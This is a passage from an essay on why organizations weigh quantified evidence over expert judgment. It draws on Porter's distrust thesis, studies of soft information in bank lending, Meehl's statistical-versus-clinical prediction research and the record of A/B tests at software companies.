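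A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the calculated balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but Porter reports that the agencies' different methods produced contradictory results. President Franklin Roosevelt called the project "dominantly an irrigation undertaking" and supported the Bureau. Congress supported the Corps and in 1944 authorized it to build the dam, at an estimated cost of $19.7 million. The Secretary of War later set the water users' share at $14.25 million.

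The dam was mostly finished by 1954, but the court fight over the acreage limit lasted another two decades. The judges described the old studies differently. Crocker wrote that they had shown greater benefits from flood control than from irrigation, and ruled for the landowners. Browning, whose court reversed that ruling, wrote that both agencies had predicted about equal benefits from the two. The figures were never firm enough to settle who should own farmland in California, but both sides found them useful in argument.

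The agencies tried to prevent a repeat by agreeing on common methods. A joint committee's 1950 report, known as the Green Book, recommended building a project at the size that yields the largest surplus of benefits over costs, and including a separable part only if that part's benefits covered its costs. The Bureau of the Budget issued its own standards in 1952. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts that when negotiation failed to produce uniform methods, the agencies had to look for a basis in economic theory. They increasingly hired academic economists, and the engineers lost some of their freedom to plan as they saw fit.

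Porter treats this as a response to distrust, but it may also have come partly from a need for coordination. Two agencies with equal expertise and different missions need a common standard even if the public trusts both. The best reply is that trusted experts could have met and settled the Kings River dispute quietly. The two agencies tried to do so and failed. Under either explanation, the Corps left its methods loose until a strong enough opponent attacked them.

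### Managers who choose what they can defend

A single manager with a difficult boss can have the same motive. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, define a defensive decision as one in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organization but deliberately picks another for self-protection. Their opening example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants to have someone else to blame.

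The three researchers surveyed managers in a large German public administration with six levels of hierarchy. Section heads received an invitation by email and passed it down through the ranks of managers below them. Perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 of the organization's roughly 20,000 managers received it, and 950 took part. The questionnaire explained what a defensive decision is and asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had had "a defensive component".

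The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one such decision, and 17 percent reported five or more. The true figures may be higher, because people tend to underreport such decisions and because superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation. But self-protection can play a part in a decision without determining it, so the average may overstate how often the organization got the worse option.

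These results support the most cynical-sounding part of Porter's argument, that officials knowingly pass over the option they believe in. They give less support to the idea that distrustful outsiders are the cause. About a third of the managers said that elected politicians directly influenced their work, and those managers reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. In the examples managers gave, the most common motive was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates (35 percent), followed by giving in to pressure from superiors (19 percent). One manager described keeping on a senior manager who was harming the team, and services were still stalled 16 months later.

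The best predictor of defensive decisions was how the manager's team dealt with failure. Managers whose teams looked for causes reported fewer defensive decisions than those whose teams looked for someone to blame, though the correlation was modest, at −0.31. The survey could not show which came first, since managers who make defensive decisions may also describe their team as quick to blame. A later experiment by Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), *Coping with uncertainty*, is better evidence about cause. It gave 315 managers in a large organization scenarios, and they made more defensive choices when the team felt unsafe for speaking up and the leader also seemed inauthentic. As a first estimate, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues put the cost of defensive decisions at 10.8 percent of that organization's annual revenue.

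The German survey had no questions about numbers, so it can't show that the defensible option is usually the quantified one. The managers' published examples are about people and staffing, and almost none involve metrics. Medicine provides more relevant evidence. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, 93 percent said they practiced defensive medicine, which included ordering scans and tests they did not think the patient needed. In court, a normal scan is a better defense than the doctor's memory of feeling sure.

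### How much distrust explains

The Kings River dispute raises the objection that a calculation hardly removes officials' discretion if they can adjust it until it gives the answer they want. A small change in one assumption can decide whether a project passes. Suppose a dam costs $20 million and yields benefits of $800,000 a year for 50 years. Analysts discount future benefits, counting a dollar in 30 years as worth less than a dollar today. At an interest rate of 2.5 percent, the benefits are worth $22.7 million today and the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.13, so the dam passes. At 4 percent, with nothing else changed, the benefits are worth $17.2 million and the ratio is 0.86, so it fails.

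Porter agrees that the numbers stayed negotiable, and much of *Trust in Numbers* describes those negotiations. He replies that following rules is "always a matter of degree". An engineer who wants to use 2.5 percent has to defend that figure to people who prefer 4, whereas an engineer relying on judgment has nothing so specific to defend. Porter is also explaining why officials adopt rules, which they may do whether or not the rules actually constrain them.

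Numbers may fail to calm suspicion. In *Water Resources People and Issues*, an oral history series from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a speaker recalled that the Pine Flat struggle made people feel that "this is just two bureaucracies fighting". A Cato Institute article on flood control in Washington State's Chehalis Basin argues that cost-benefit analysis has added to the gridlock there and that the case is typical.

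Porter's later work is gloomier about manipulation. *Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) examines the cure rates of nineteenth-century mental asylums. Donors and legislators used these rates to judge the institutions, and some American asylums came to report curing 90 percent of recent cases. Samuel Woodward, the superintendent at Worcester, Massachusetts, reached his record figures by dividing cures by discharges and leaving out patients who had died. Porter calls judging an institution by a few numbers, or ideally one, "thin prescription". It is meant to stop people from making excuses, but it also gives them a reason to fight over the number.

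Porter describes a loop in taxation in which suspicion leads to a rule, clever people find ways around it, and the authorities respond with more rules. Nobody goes back to trusting judgment, because the cheating has given them even less reason to. Porter's preface to the 2020 Princeton University Press reissue of *Trust in Numbers* discusses the current infatuation with quantitative methods, especially where science and bureaucracy meet. On his UCLA faculty page, *Theodore Porter*, he writes that "creative, self-interested deception" often undermines faith in simple numerical facts. Officials can also end up having to defend a figure that was meant to protect them, as happened with estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967.

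Private companies are a bigger problem for the theory. Google tested its shades of blue even though no hostile legislature was demanding proof. Porter concedes part of this, saying of accountants that "where there is money there are bound to be numbers". In his account, distrust explains only why the profession came to deal in almost nothing but numbers. He also remarks, in an interview in Porter and Florin's *The Greatest Number*, that businesses now gather data from clicks and purchases on a scale once possible only for governments.

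A defender of the theory could answer that companies have many outsiders too. Shareholders distrust executives, headquarters distrusts the branches, and Douglas Bowman's colleagues at Google evidently didn't trust his design judgment. This answer has some merit, but it broadens the theory considerably. If any colleague who asks for evidence counts as a distrustful outsider, then distrust is present in every organization and can't explain why some rely on numbers more than others. A company may also use numbers because the person deciding is several levels above the person who knows the situation. And the participants in the experiments by Chang and colleagues favored numbers even when they had nobody to answer to.

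The theory is more convincing as a narrower claim. Organizations count things for many reasons, most of them sensible, but distrust helps to explain the odder cases in which experts follow a rule they consider worse than their own judgment. These cases should be most common where a decision can be appealed, audited or challenged in court.

The remaining objection is that Porter makes numbers sound like protection for officials, when outsiders have often used them against officials. In 1877, for example, Pliny Earle, the superintendent of another Massachusetts asylum, went back over old asylum records and found that very few institutions had corrected their figures for patients who relapsed. One patient at an asylum Earle had once run had been admitted 59 times in 29 years and counted as recovered 46 times. Earle would have had no figures to check if the asylums had offered only the opinion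 of experienced doctors that most patients got better.

Publishing figures has also exposed the Army Corps of Engineers to criticism. In the 1940s, railroads and utilities could cross-examine its engineers only because the engineers had published their figures. In 2003 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the figures for a project to strengthen the levees around Sacramento, after the project's cost had risen sharply. Its report, *Corps Of Engineers*, concluded that the Corps needed to analyze costs and benefits better.

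This fits Porter's theory better than it may seem, because a calculation reassures suspicious people only if they could in principle catch a mistake in it. But exposing a mistake can be slow. Earle's recount came decades after Woodward published his cure rates, and it took someone who had run asylums to know where to look. Meanwhile, legislators had decided to build more asylums because of the published rates.

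There is also a moral case for this protection. Porter is sympathetic to expert judgment, but he doesn't want a welfare system in which a few officials decide who needs help. In Porter and Florin, he says that such officials might favor people close to them, even without ill will, and that this is especially bad for people seen as different. Distrust of discretion is sometimes justified, and an applicant whom an official has treated unfairly may prefer a crude rule. Porter thinks a welfare system could let professionals temper its rules, though this would require trusting the professionals.

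## The view that unquantified judgment is lost on its way up a hierarchy

On this view, numbers get more weight because they are more likely than judgment to reach the person who decides intact. In a large organization, that person may work several levels above the professionals and hundreds of miles away. A branch manager's sense that a borrower is honest, for example, rests on years of dealings that nobody at headquarters took part in. Trusting the professionals doesn't help much if what they know never reaches the person who decides. This can happen even where no manager has stopped noticing things and no official fears outsiders.

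### Scott's forests

James Scott applied this idea to governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). A government taxes, drafts and polices people its officials will never meet, so they need descriptions simple enough to use from the capital. Scott traces how officials got these descriptions through permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and maps showing who owned each field. He doesn't deny that these were useful, but he worries about officials who then remake a place to match the description and lose whatever it left out. *Scott's social imagination* (2010) describes "high modernism", Scott's term for the attitude behind the grandest of these schemes, and finds it among farm specialists, city planners and revolutionaries.

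Scott's opening example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests would bring in, and foresters drew up tables for estimating the timber in a stand of trees. The tables left out the fodder, firewood, resin and medicinal plants that villagers took from the same woods. Foresters then began to grow forests that fit the tables. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, describes how they cleared the old woods and planted Norway spruce, the tree with the highest yield, in an evenly spaced grid.

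The first crop was a great success. But a spruce takes around eighty years to mature, so the damage didn't show for about a century. In the second rotation, output fell by 20 to 30 percent, according to *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, an essay on the book. According to Scott, the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood, insects and fungi that kept the old forest's soil fertile.

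Scott borrows the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes destroy or ignore. In one of his examples, a captain who has crossed an ocean hands over to a local pilot to enter port, because the pilot knows that harbor's currents and sandbars, and a chart records only part of this knowledge.

The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing the book in 1999, complained that Scott had not acknowledged the Austrian economists, who had made much the same argument decades earlier. The omission matters because the best known of them, Friedrich Hayek, reached a different conclusion about numbers. Hayek wrote in 1945 that knowledge of local circumstances "cannot enter into statistics", but he thought that prices put it to use anyway. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without knowing why. A price is a very simple number, so if Hayek is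 right, the danger lies in sending numbers to a center that decides for everyone, not in the numbers themselves. Scott would not have accepted markets as the solution, since he thought that large-scale capitalism simplifies as much as any state does.

The spruce forests are also an imperfect example of knowledge getting lost on its way to the top. Villagers knew what they used the old woods for, but probably none of them could have told a minister what a second crop of spruce would do to the soil. Because Scott set out to explain failures, his book can't show how often simplification does harm. To find that out, it helps to have many similar decisions with recorded results, which banks have.

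### Hard and soft information

Economists who study lending distinguish hard information from soft information. Hard information can be recorded as numbers and checked by someone who did not collect it, while soft information depends on the person who holds it. In their review *Information: Hard and Soft* (2019), José Liberti and Mitchell Petersen treat these as two ends of a scale. The income on a mortgage applicant's tax returns is close to the hard end.

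Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, gives an example of soft information. A loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company may come to believe that the president is "honest, prudent, and hardworking", and so a good candidate for a loan without collateral. The officer has no way to document this in a report. Rating the president's honesty 6 out of 7 doesn't help much, because a reader at headquarters can't tell whether another officer would have given a 4.

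Hard information has become more common. Stein cites Petersen and Raghuram Rajan, who found that the average distance between small American firms and their bankers grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 in the 1990s. They took this as a sign that banks were relying more on records and less on acquaintance.

### Why staff stop looking

Stein worries that nobody will collect soft information in the first place, rather than that it will get garbled on the way up. He imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who spends months getting to know local businesses. Someone higher up then decides that the prospects are better in Tulsa and moves the money there. The officer can't prove that Little Rock deserved it, and the superior can't take the officer's word, because every officer wants more money to lend and would praise the local businesses regardless. An officer who expects months of work to be wasted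 this way won't do it.

In Stein's model, a firm has two divisions with two possible projects each, and every project is equally likely to be good or bad. In his example, a bad project earns 5 cents on one dollar, while a good one earns 10 cents on one dollar and 19 cents on two. A manager who has two dollars and doesn't know which projects are good puts one dollar into each of a division's two projects. Half the time, one project is good and the other bad, and a manager who knows which is which can earn 19 cents instead of 15 by putting both dollars into the good one. That knowledge is therefore worth 2 cents on average.

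Now suppose both managers report to a chief executive, who can tell when a division has two good projects and then gives that division all the money. One time in four, the other division has two good projects, which leaves the manager with nothing to invest. The value of knowing therefore falls from 2 cents to 1.5, and the manager does less research. The firm may still gain overall, because moving money to the better division also has value. Stein claims only that this flexibility has a larger drawback when information is soft.

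With hard information, the effect is reversed. A manager who can document good news can win a bigger budget, and managers in the model care about the size of their operations as well as the profits. On the same scale, research that they can always document is worth more than 27 cents to them, so they would choose it over soft research even if it succeeded only a tenth as often. Stein concludes that a hierarchy may end up with many people working extremely hard at "creating the wrong kind of information".

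A simpler calculation shows how suddenly the supply can stop. Suppose a product tester can search for faults that only an experienced person would sense. A search finds a fault with probability 0.3, a fault that somebody acts on is worth 10 to the tester, and searching costs the tester 1 in effort. If the decider acts on such reports with probability *a*, the expected gain from a search is

0.3 × 10 × *a* − 1 = 3*a* − 1.

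Searching is worthwhile for the tester only if *a*, the chance that a report leads to action, is above one third. A tester whose reports lead to action half the time gains 0.5 per search, but one whose reports lead to action a fifth of the time loses 0.4 and stops searching. Moving from a half to a fifth therefore ends the reports entirely, though the decider may see it as a modest increase in caution. The harm the fault would do to the company doesn't affect the tester's choice unless the tester shares that harm.

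The tester may also switch to worse methods. Suppose a standard check costs the same and finds faults only half as often, but produces a number that the decider always acts on. The tester's net gain from this check is 0.15 × 10 − 1, or 0.5. If the decider acts on fewer than half of the soft reports, the tester gains more by using the standard check.

Some real testers would keep searching for a long time without encouragement, out of professional pride, but the arithmetic suggests that an organization could settle into either of two habits. In one, the decider listens, so testers search carefully and their reports are worth hearing. In the other, the decider doesn't listen, so testers stop searching, and the decider is right to ignore their remaining reports because they are mostly guesses. Stein finds a similar pair in his model, and a firm can get stuck in the worse of the two. In a "control-freak"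 firm, the chief executive intervenes often and managers are discouraged, while the reverse is true in a "laissez-faire" firm.

*Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* provides some direct evidence about the supply of such information. It examines a financial institution that changed its hierarchy and gave some loan officers more authority. Those officers put more effort into soft information and relied on it more, relative to hard information, than officers who received only part of the authority or none.

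### Evidence from bank lending

If Stein is right, large banks should be worse than small ones at lending to firms that have little on paper. Berger, Miller and three colleagues, including Stein, tested this in *Does Function Follow Organizational Form?* (2002) on 1,131 American firms with fewer than 500 employees. About 43 percent of the firms had no formal financial records, so a banker had to learn about them in some other way.

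Firms choose their banks, and a firm in trouble may seek out a small one, so simply comparing the customers of large and small banks would be misleading. Berger and colleagues therefore looked for firms that had little choice. They predicted the size of each firm's bank partly from the typical size of banks in the area and from how freely the state had let banks open branches. They used the predicted size to estimate how the lending relationship would differ between a fairly small bank and a fairly large one.

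| | Bank with $163 million in assets | Bank with $7.69 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that firm and bank deal mainly by phone or mail | 15% | 38% |
| Length of the relationship | 8.8 years | 4.5 years |
| Chance that the bank is the firm's only lender | 74% | 27% |
| Share of supplier credit that the firm pays late | 26% | 43% |

The larger bank's customers were also more than twice as far away. The last row matters most because it suggests that firms could not get enough credit. Borrowing from suppliers is expensive. Under common terms, a firm that passes up a 2 percent discount for prompt payment is in effect borrowing at 43.5 percent a year, so a firm that pays its suppliers late probably can't borrow enough from its bank. But only 546 firms supplied this figure, and the result is no longer statistically significant when the prediction uses only state branching laws, which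 is arguably the cleaner method.

Berger and colleagues had to infer what the banks knew, but Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, could read it in the files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each client, a loan officer recorded figures from audited accounts and graded qualities such as the management's professionalism from 1 to 7. The bank's manual had already determined which of five levels, the lowest being the loan officer, would approve the loan. Because the officer had no say in this, and Liberti and Mian could compare clients assessed by the same officer, the results probably don't just reflect differences between clients or between officers.

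At the upper three levels, the credit limit depended more on the audited figures and less on the officer's grades. A rise of one hundredth of a standard deviation in the audited score added about 0.8 percent more to the limit at these levels than at the lower two, and the same rise in the officer's grades added about 0.7 percent less.

The loan officer's grades lost influence abruptly at the third level, seemingly because of location more than rank. Approvers at the second level always worked in the officer's branch, and those at the fourth and fifth never did. At the third level, 17 clients had an approver in the branch and 37 had one elsewhere, and the approvers in the branch gave the grades much more weight. The grades also lost less influence if the officer had been with the bank for at least seven years. Both findings suggest that soft information can move up a hierarchy when the people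 involved know each other.

In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, giving a fact as a number was enough to increase its influence. The officers' grades in Argentina were already numbers, but the distant approvers, who couldn't check them, still discounted them. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) studied a large European bank that included its officers' judgment in its credit scores, and similarly found that firms that applied to distant branches received less credit than others with the same score. Asking experts to rate their concerns from one to ten may therefore do little to persuade a reader who doesn't know the experts.

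This evidence does not prove that the distant approvers made worse decisions. Liberti and Mian found no consistent difference in later defaults or profits between clients approved at high and low levels, though Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 makes those outcomes a poor test. The best evidence of harm comes from an Indian bank with roughly 2,000 branches. The bank added a layer of management to any branch whose deposits and loans had stayed above a threshold for eight quarters in a row. Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, compared these branches with others in the same district over the same period, using loans small enough for the lowest level of manager to approve.

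After the change, new lending fell by 9.9 percent, delinquencies on the loans the branches did make were 30 percent higher, and returns were 15 percent lower. This suggests that the branches knew less about their borrowers, since greater caution alone would have reduced losses as well as lending. Loan sizes also became more uniform, as they would if staff were less able to tell borrowers apart.

The new layer also had an advantage. Upgraded branches had more senior managers, who could approve larger loans previously sent to a regional office. The branches began to gather more information about these loans. This did not make up for the losses on small loans, but the bank as a whole may have gained because the regional offices now had time for other work.

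### Paying for the task that has a number

A company can lose soft information through its pay scheme without adding any layers to its hierarchy. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how this happens, using a model of an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose school wants both higher test scores and more curious pupils.

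Suppose the teacher is willing to work forty hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind whether the hours go to curiosity or test practice, so the teacher splits them as the school asks. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, each hour spent on curiosity costs the teacher money, and all forty hours go to test practice. The best bonus for the measurable task may therefore be none, even if the tests are accurate and nobody cheats. This depends on the two tasks competing for the same person's time, so an employer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving them to different people and paying only the person with the measurable task by results.

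Banks have had this problem with their loan officers. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank that in 2005 began paying about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division by the volume they lent and kept the rest on salary. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, explains that officers were grouped by which old personnel computer system they belonged to, which was unrelated to performance. The officers paid by volume lent more aggressively, and more of their loans defaulted.

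Bonuses do less damage when they cover more of the job. In *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, Behr, Drexler and colleagues studied a bank that rewarded volume but also penalized poor performance. Officers in danger of losing their bonus looked harder for new borrowers and monitored their existing ones more closely.

### When a superior is right to discount soft reports

In *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues examined 550 credit applications from companies to the Italian branches of a large European bank. They scored loan officers' written comments by counting positive and negative words. Favorable comments made approval more likely and faster, but both effects were weaker at branches farther from headquarters. Officers could earn bonuses for the amount they lent, which gave the bank good reason to doubt their praise.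 Cerchiello and colleagues think senior managers suspected distant officers of exaggerating.

That suspicion was understandable but may have gone too far. The comments strongly predicted which companies would default, and Cerchiello and colleagues recommend using them, especially when they come from distant branches. *Making Sense of Soft Information* likewise reports that a credit union's loans were less likely to go bad when staff had used more soft information.

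Elsewhere the suspicion seems to have been justified. Skrastins and Vig compared Indian states by the share of people who had paid a bribe for banking services, usually to get a loan. The extra layer of management did much less harm in the more corrupt states, probably because some staff there had been using their discretion to favor borrowers who paid them, so the bank lost less by restricting it. Where soft reports are often self-serving and nobody can tell which ones are, passing on only hard information may be the best policy available, even though it discards some honest judgment.

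Loan officers can manipulate even hard information. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied officers who were paid by loan volume and whose lending decisions rested on hard information alone. The officers could no longer argue for a borrower, but they still controlled what went into the calculation. When an application fell short of the cutoff, they entered the data again, sometimes several times, until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default.

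Giving a number to people who already have soft information can even encourage them to use that information. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* reports a randomized trial at a bank that used soft information to lend to small businesses. Giving its credit committees a computed score for each applicant made lending more profitable and reduced the need for managers to step in. The committees put in more effort even when they only expected to receive a score. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a similar arrangement at a lender where an AI model recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the borrower and makes the final decision, so the officer doesn't have to convince anyone else of what they learned in the interview.

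Loan officers also differ from the safety reviewers whose warnings critics of metrics worry about. An officer's soft reports mostly give the bank reasons to approve a loan, and the officer gains when it does. A reviewer's unease is a reason to wait, and voicing it may only lead to an argument with colleagues. If a bank discounts praise from an officer who is paid by loan volume, it should, by the same logic, take that officer's doubts very seriously, because the officer loses money by expressing them. For the same reason, officers may easily stop voicing such doubts. In the tester's calculation, halving the personal value of a fault that somebody acts on, from 10 to 5, raises the threshold for searching from one third to two thirds.

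Reviewers can have selfish motives too. If a company blames them for every fault they miss and never for a false alarm, they have reason to raise the alarm freely. A sensible superior will discount their warnings, but it is hard to know by how much. A bank finds out within a few years which loans have gone bad and can compare each officer's opinions with the results, but a company that postpones a launch because of a warning may never learn whether the warning was right.

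## The view that numbers usually deserve to win

Psychologists have compared the predictions of psychiatrists, parole boards and college admissions staff with what later happened, and simple formulas have mostly been more accurate than the experts. On this evidence, a manager may trust a number over a colleague just because the number is more likely to be right, even if the manager has no blind spot, doesn't fear outsiders and sits next to the colleague. This reasoning is close to McNamara's own defense of counting.

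### Clinical and statistical prediction

The classic comparison is in a short 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also practiced psychotherapy. Meehl distinguished two ways of turning information about a person, such as test scores, age and an interviewer's ratings, into a forecast. In clinical prediction, someone considers the information, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a formula or table produces the forecast, so two clerks using it would get the same answer.

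Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared statistical prediction with human judgment, on questions such as whether a prisoner would violate parole or a student would do well in college. Grove and Meehl noted in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the statistical method had done at least as well in every one. Meehl wrote in a preface that later studies "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way" (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

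*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard meta-analysis, pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average, roughly the difference between being right in 73 cases out of 100 and in 66. On one count, 64 studies favored the formula, 8 favored the expert and 64 were about even. Other cutoffs for a clear win lowered the formulas' share to 33 percent and raised the experts' to as much as 16 percent. Formulas were still more accurate when the experts had more experience.

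Nearly half of the studies were close to ties, so the results don't show that experts are useless. But a psychiatrist's time is expensive and a formula costs almost nothing to apply, so a tie is a decent argument for using the formula.

Clinicians often objected that they were treating one patient, not an average. Meehl, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, answered in 1989 that someone forced to play Russian roulette just once would still care whether the gun held one bullet or five. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later appraisal of Meehl's work, says nobody has significantly improved on his original defense of applying group statistics to individuals.

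### How far experts disagree

Experts lose partly because they are inconsistent. A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, but two experts may disagree about it, and one expert may judge it differently on different days. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". They write in *When noise influences decision making* (2021), an extract from their book *Noise*, that "wherever you look at human judgments, you are likely to find noise".

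Managers seem to underestimate how much experts' judgments vary. *How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports a survey that asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected between experts judging the same thing. The median answer was 10 percent, but the real figure can be four or five times that. When underwriters at one insurance company independently priced the same cases, the median difference between two underwriters' prices was 55 percent of the average of the two. If one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700.

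These errors don't cancel out for the insurer. Customers who are quoted too much go elsewhere, and those who are quoted too little stay and cost the company money. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a longtime customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same file to two offices. The quotes were so different that the customer took the business to a competitor.

Averaging several independent opinions reduces noise. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the average of four opinions varies half as much as a single opinion, and the average of nine varies a third as much. Collecting several opinions is slow and expensive, whereas a formula has no noise to average out. A formula can still be wrong in the same direction every time, which the Victorian actuaries called "uniform errors". The insurer's test measured how far its underwriters disagreed, but it didn't show which of them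 had the right price.

### What software companies found when they tested their ideas

Software companies can check their experts' opinions more easily than most organizations can. In an A/B test, a company gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. Ron Kohavi, who led the team that spread the practice at Microsoft, has published many of the results.

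Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, report that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the metric they were designed to improve. Another third made no real difference, and the rest made things worse. Each idea had seemed good enough to someone to be built. Teams may be more likely to test ideas they doubt, which would make the success rate look lower than it should. But Amazon commonly tested every new feature, and its success rate was also below half.

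The same paper reports that when Microsoft's real estate site tested six designs for a search box, three of 21 people guessed which would win, about as many as random guessing would produce. Microsoft also offered a polo shirt to anyone who could correctly guess the results of six out of eight past tests, choosing each time between version A, version B and no clear difference. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. The average score was 2.3, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing.

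Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) later collected success rates from several companies in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, but warned that the figures are approximate and that companies count differently. More recently, Spotify's *Beyond Winning* added a figure for the two parts of the company that run about 80 percent of its experiments, and *Squoosh Bench* (2026) added data from 318 past website tests in seven industries.

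| Where the tests ran | Share in which the new version won |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Spotify | 12% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |
| 318 website tests | 43% |

The low figures don't mean that nine ideas in ten are bad. Spotify uses many tests to check that a technical change does no harm, and such a test can succeed without producing a winner. Large companies have also been improving the same pages for years, so the easy gains are gone. New versions won more often on the 318 websites, perhaps because those sites had more left to fix or because people are more likely to keep records of tests that worked. Even there, the original version won 113 tests, the new one won 137, and 68 were inconclusive.

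Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that Spotify withdraws 42 percent of the features it tests, though all of them have passed an internal review. The article advertises Spotify's testing software, and it is unclear whether every withdrawn feature did harm or some merely failed to help. Rydberg also argues that AI tools have made features easier to build. When building took more effort, teams had to argue about which ideas deserved it. A team that now ships 40 features a quarter instead of 10, with ideas of the same quality, also ships four times as many bad ones unless it tests them.

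Most effects are also far too small for anyone to notice by looking at a page. Over a year and a half, 250 experiments on Airbnb's search raised the share of visitors who booked by a total of 6 percent, and the average successful change contributed 0.3 percent. Even large effects can go unnoticed when nobody runs a test. Microsoft once replaced a yes-or-no rating on its Office website with five stars and lost over 80 percent of responses, and it took eight months to detect the problem and replace the new version.

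### When the number is the weaker evidence

When few ideas work, many of the apparent winners in tests are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 80 of them work, which is the success rate at Airbnb search. Tests of normal size detect about 80 percent of real gains, so they would find 64 of the 80. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, luck alone would also make 2.5 percent of the other 920 ideas look like improvements, adding 23 false wins. So 23 of the 87 apparent winners, or 26 percent, do nothing. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* derives the same figure with Bayes' rule. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, estimates that 18 to 25 percent of the results significant at the 5 percent level were false.

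Small tests are less reliable. In 2023 a marketing journal published an experiment with 919 visits in which rounding the corners of web elements increased clicks by 55 percent. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Power Analysis is Essential* that detecting even a 2 percent improvement in that experiment would have taken about 516,000 users for each version. They repeated the comparison on three websites with at least 1.9 million users each and found gains of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, none of them statistically significant.

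Before any of those results came in, 87 people who had worked on more than ten A/B tests answered an informal poll that was open to anyone. Their median prediction was a gain of 0.1 percent, which was far closer to the truth than the published figure. They had seen many test results and knew that a 55 percent gain from a button was absurd. Trusting that figure over their skepticism would have been a plain case of legibility bias.

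### Numbers as a check on rank

Another argument for numbers is political and doesn't depend on their being more accurate on average. A junior employee can't easily dispute a vice president's instinct, but can run a test or find a mistake in a calculation. The 2009 Microsoft paper calls the alternative to numbers the HiPPO, for "highest-paid person's opinion", and the team gave away thousands of toy hippos to make the point.

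The best example for this view comes from Amazon. Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on the items in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice president in marketing strongly opposed it, arguing that it would distract people from paying, and Linden's superiors told him to stop working on it. Linden tested it anyway. The feature proved highly beneficial, and other sites copied it.

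Some managers at Microsoft saw testing as a threat to their jobs because they decided what to build. Kohavi and colleagues (2009) heard objections such as "we know what to do. It's in our DNA". That may have been sincere, but an appeal to experience can also hide the favoritism that Porter's distrustful outsiders suspect. Telling favoritism, noise and good judgment apart requires a record of many decisions.

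Rank still matters, however, because somebody has to choose the metric. Linden's test could settle the argument because everyone at Amazon agreed that sales mattered. A dispute about advertisements on Microsoft's MSN home page was harder to settle. The advertising team expected three extra offers to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. A 12-day test found that they reduced clicks on the page by 0.35 percent, but the staff couldn't compare that loss with the revenue until they estimated what a click was worth. They did this in two ways and got answers close enough to agree on. The lost clicks were worth more than the ads, so the company dropped the idea. If the two estimates had been far apart, whoever had the authority to choose between them would have decided the matter.

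### Broken legs and missing observations

In most of the prediction studies, the expert and the formula worked from the same recorded information, so the studies compare two ways of combining it. The insurer's underwriters likewise all read the same files. This evidence can't show that unrecorded observations, such as the senior nurse's sense that the night staff are close to quitting, are worthless.

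Grove and Meehl thought the eight studies that favored experts probably reflected a mixture of chance and the experts having more information than the formula. But extra information doesn't always help. In the 2000 meta-analysis, experts did relatively worse against formulas when the evidence included interviews, perhaps because a vivid conversation distracts from duller facts that predict better.

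Meehl gave an example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose an equation using age, profession and personality gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the equation, because it has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in the data.

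The broken-leg example works because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly keeps someone home for the evening. Most exceptions that experts claim to see are less clear. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, which usually makes them less accurate than the formula alone.

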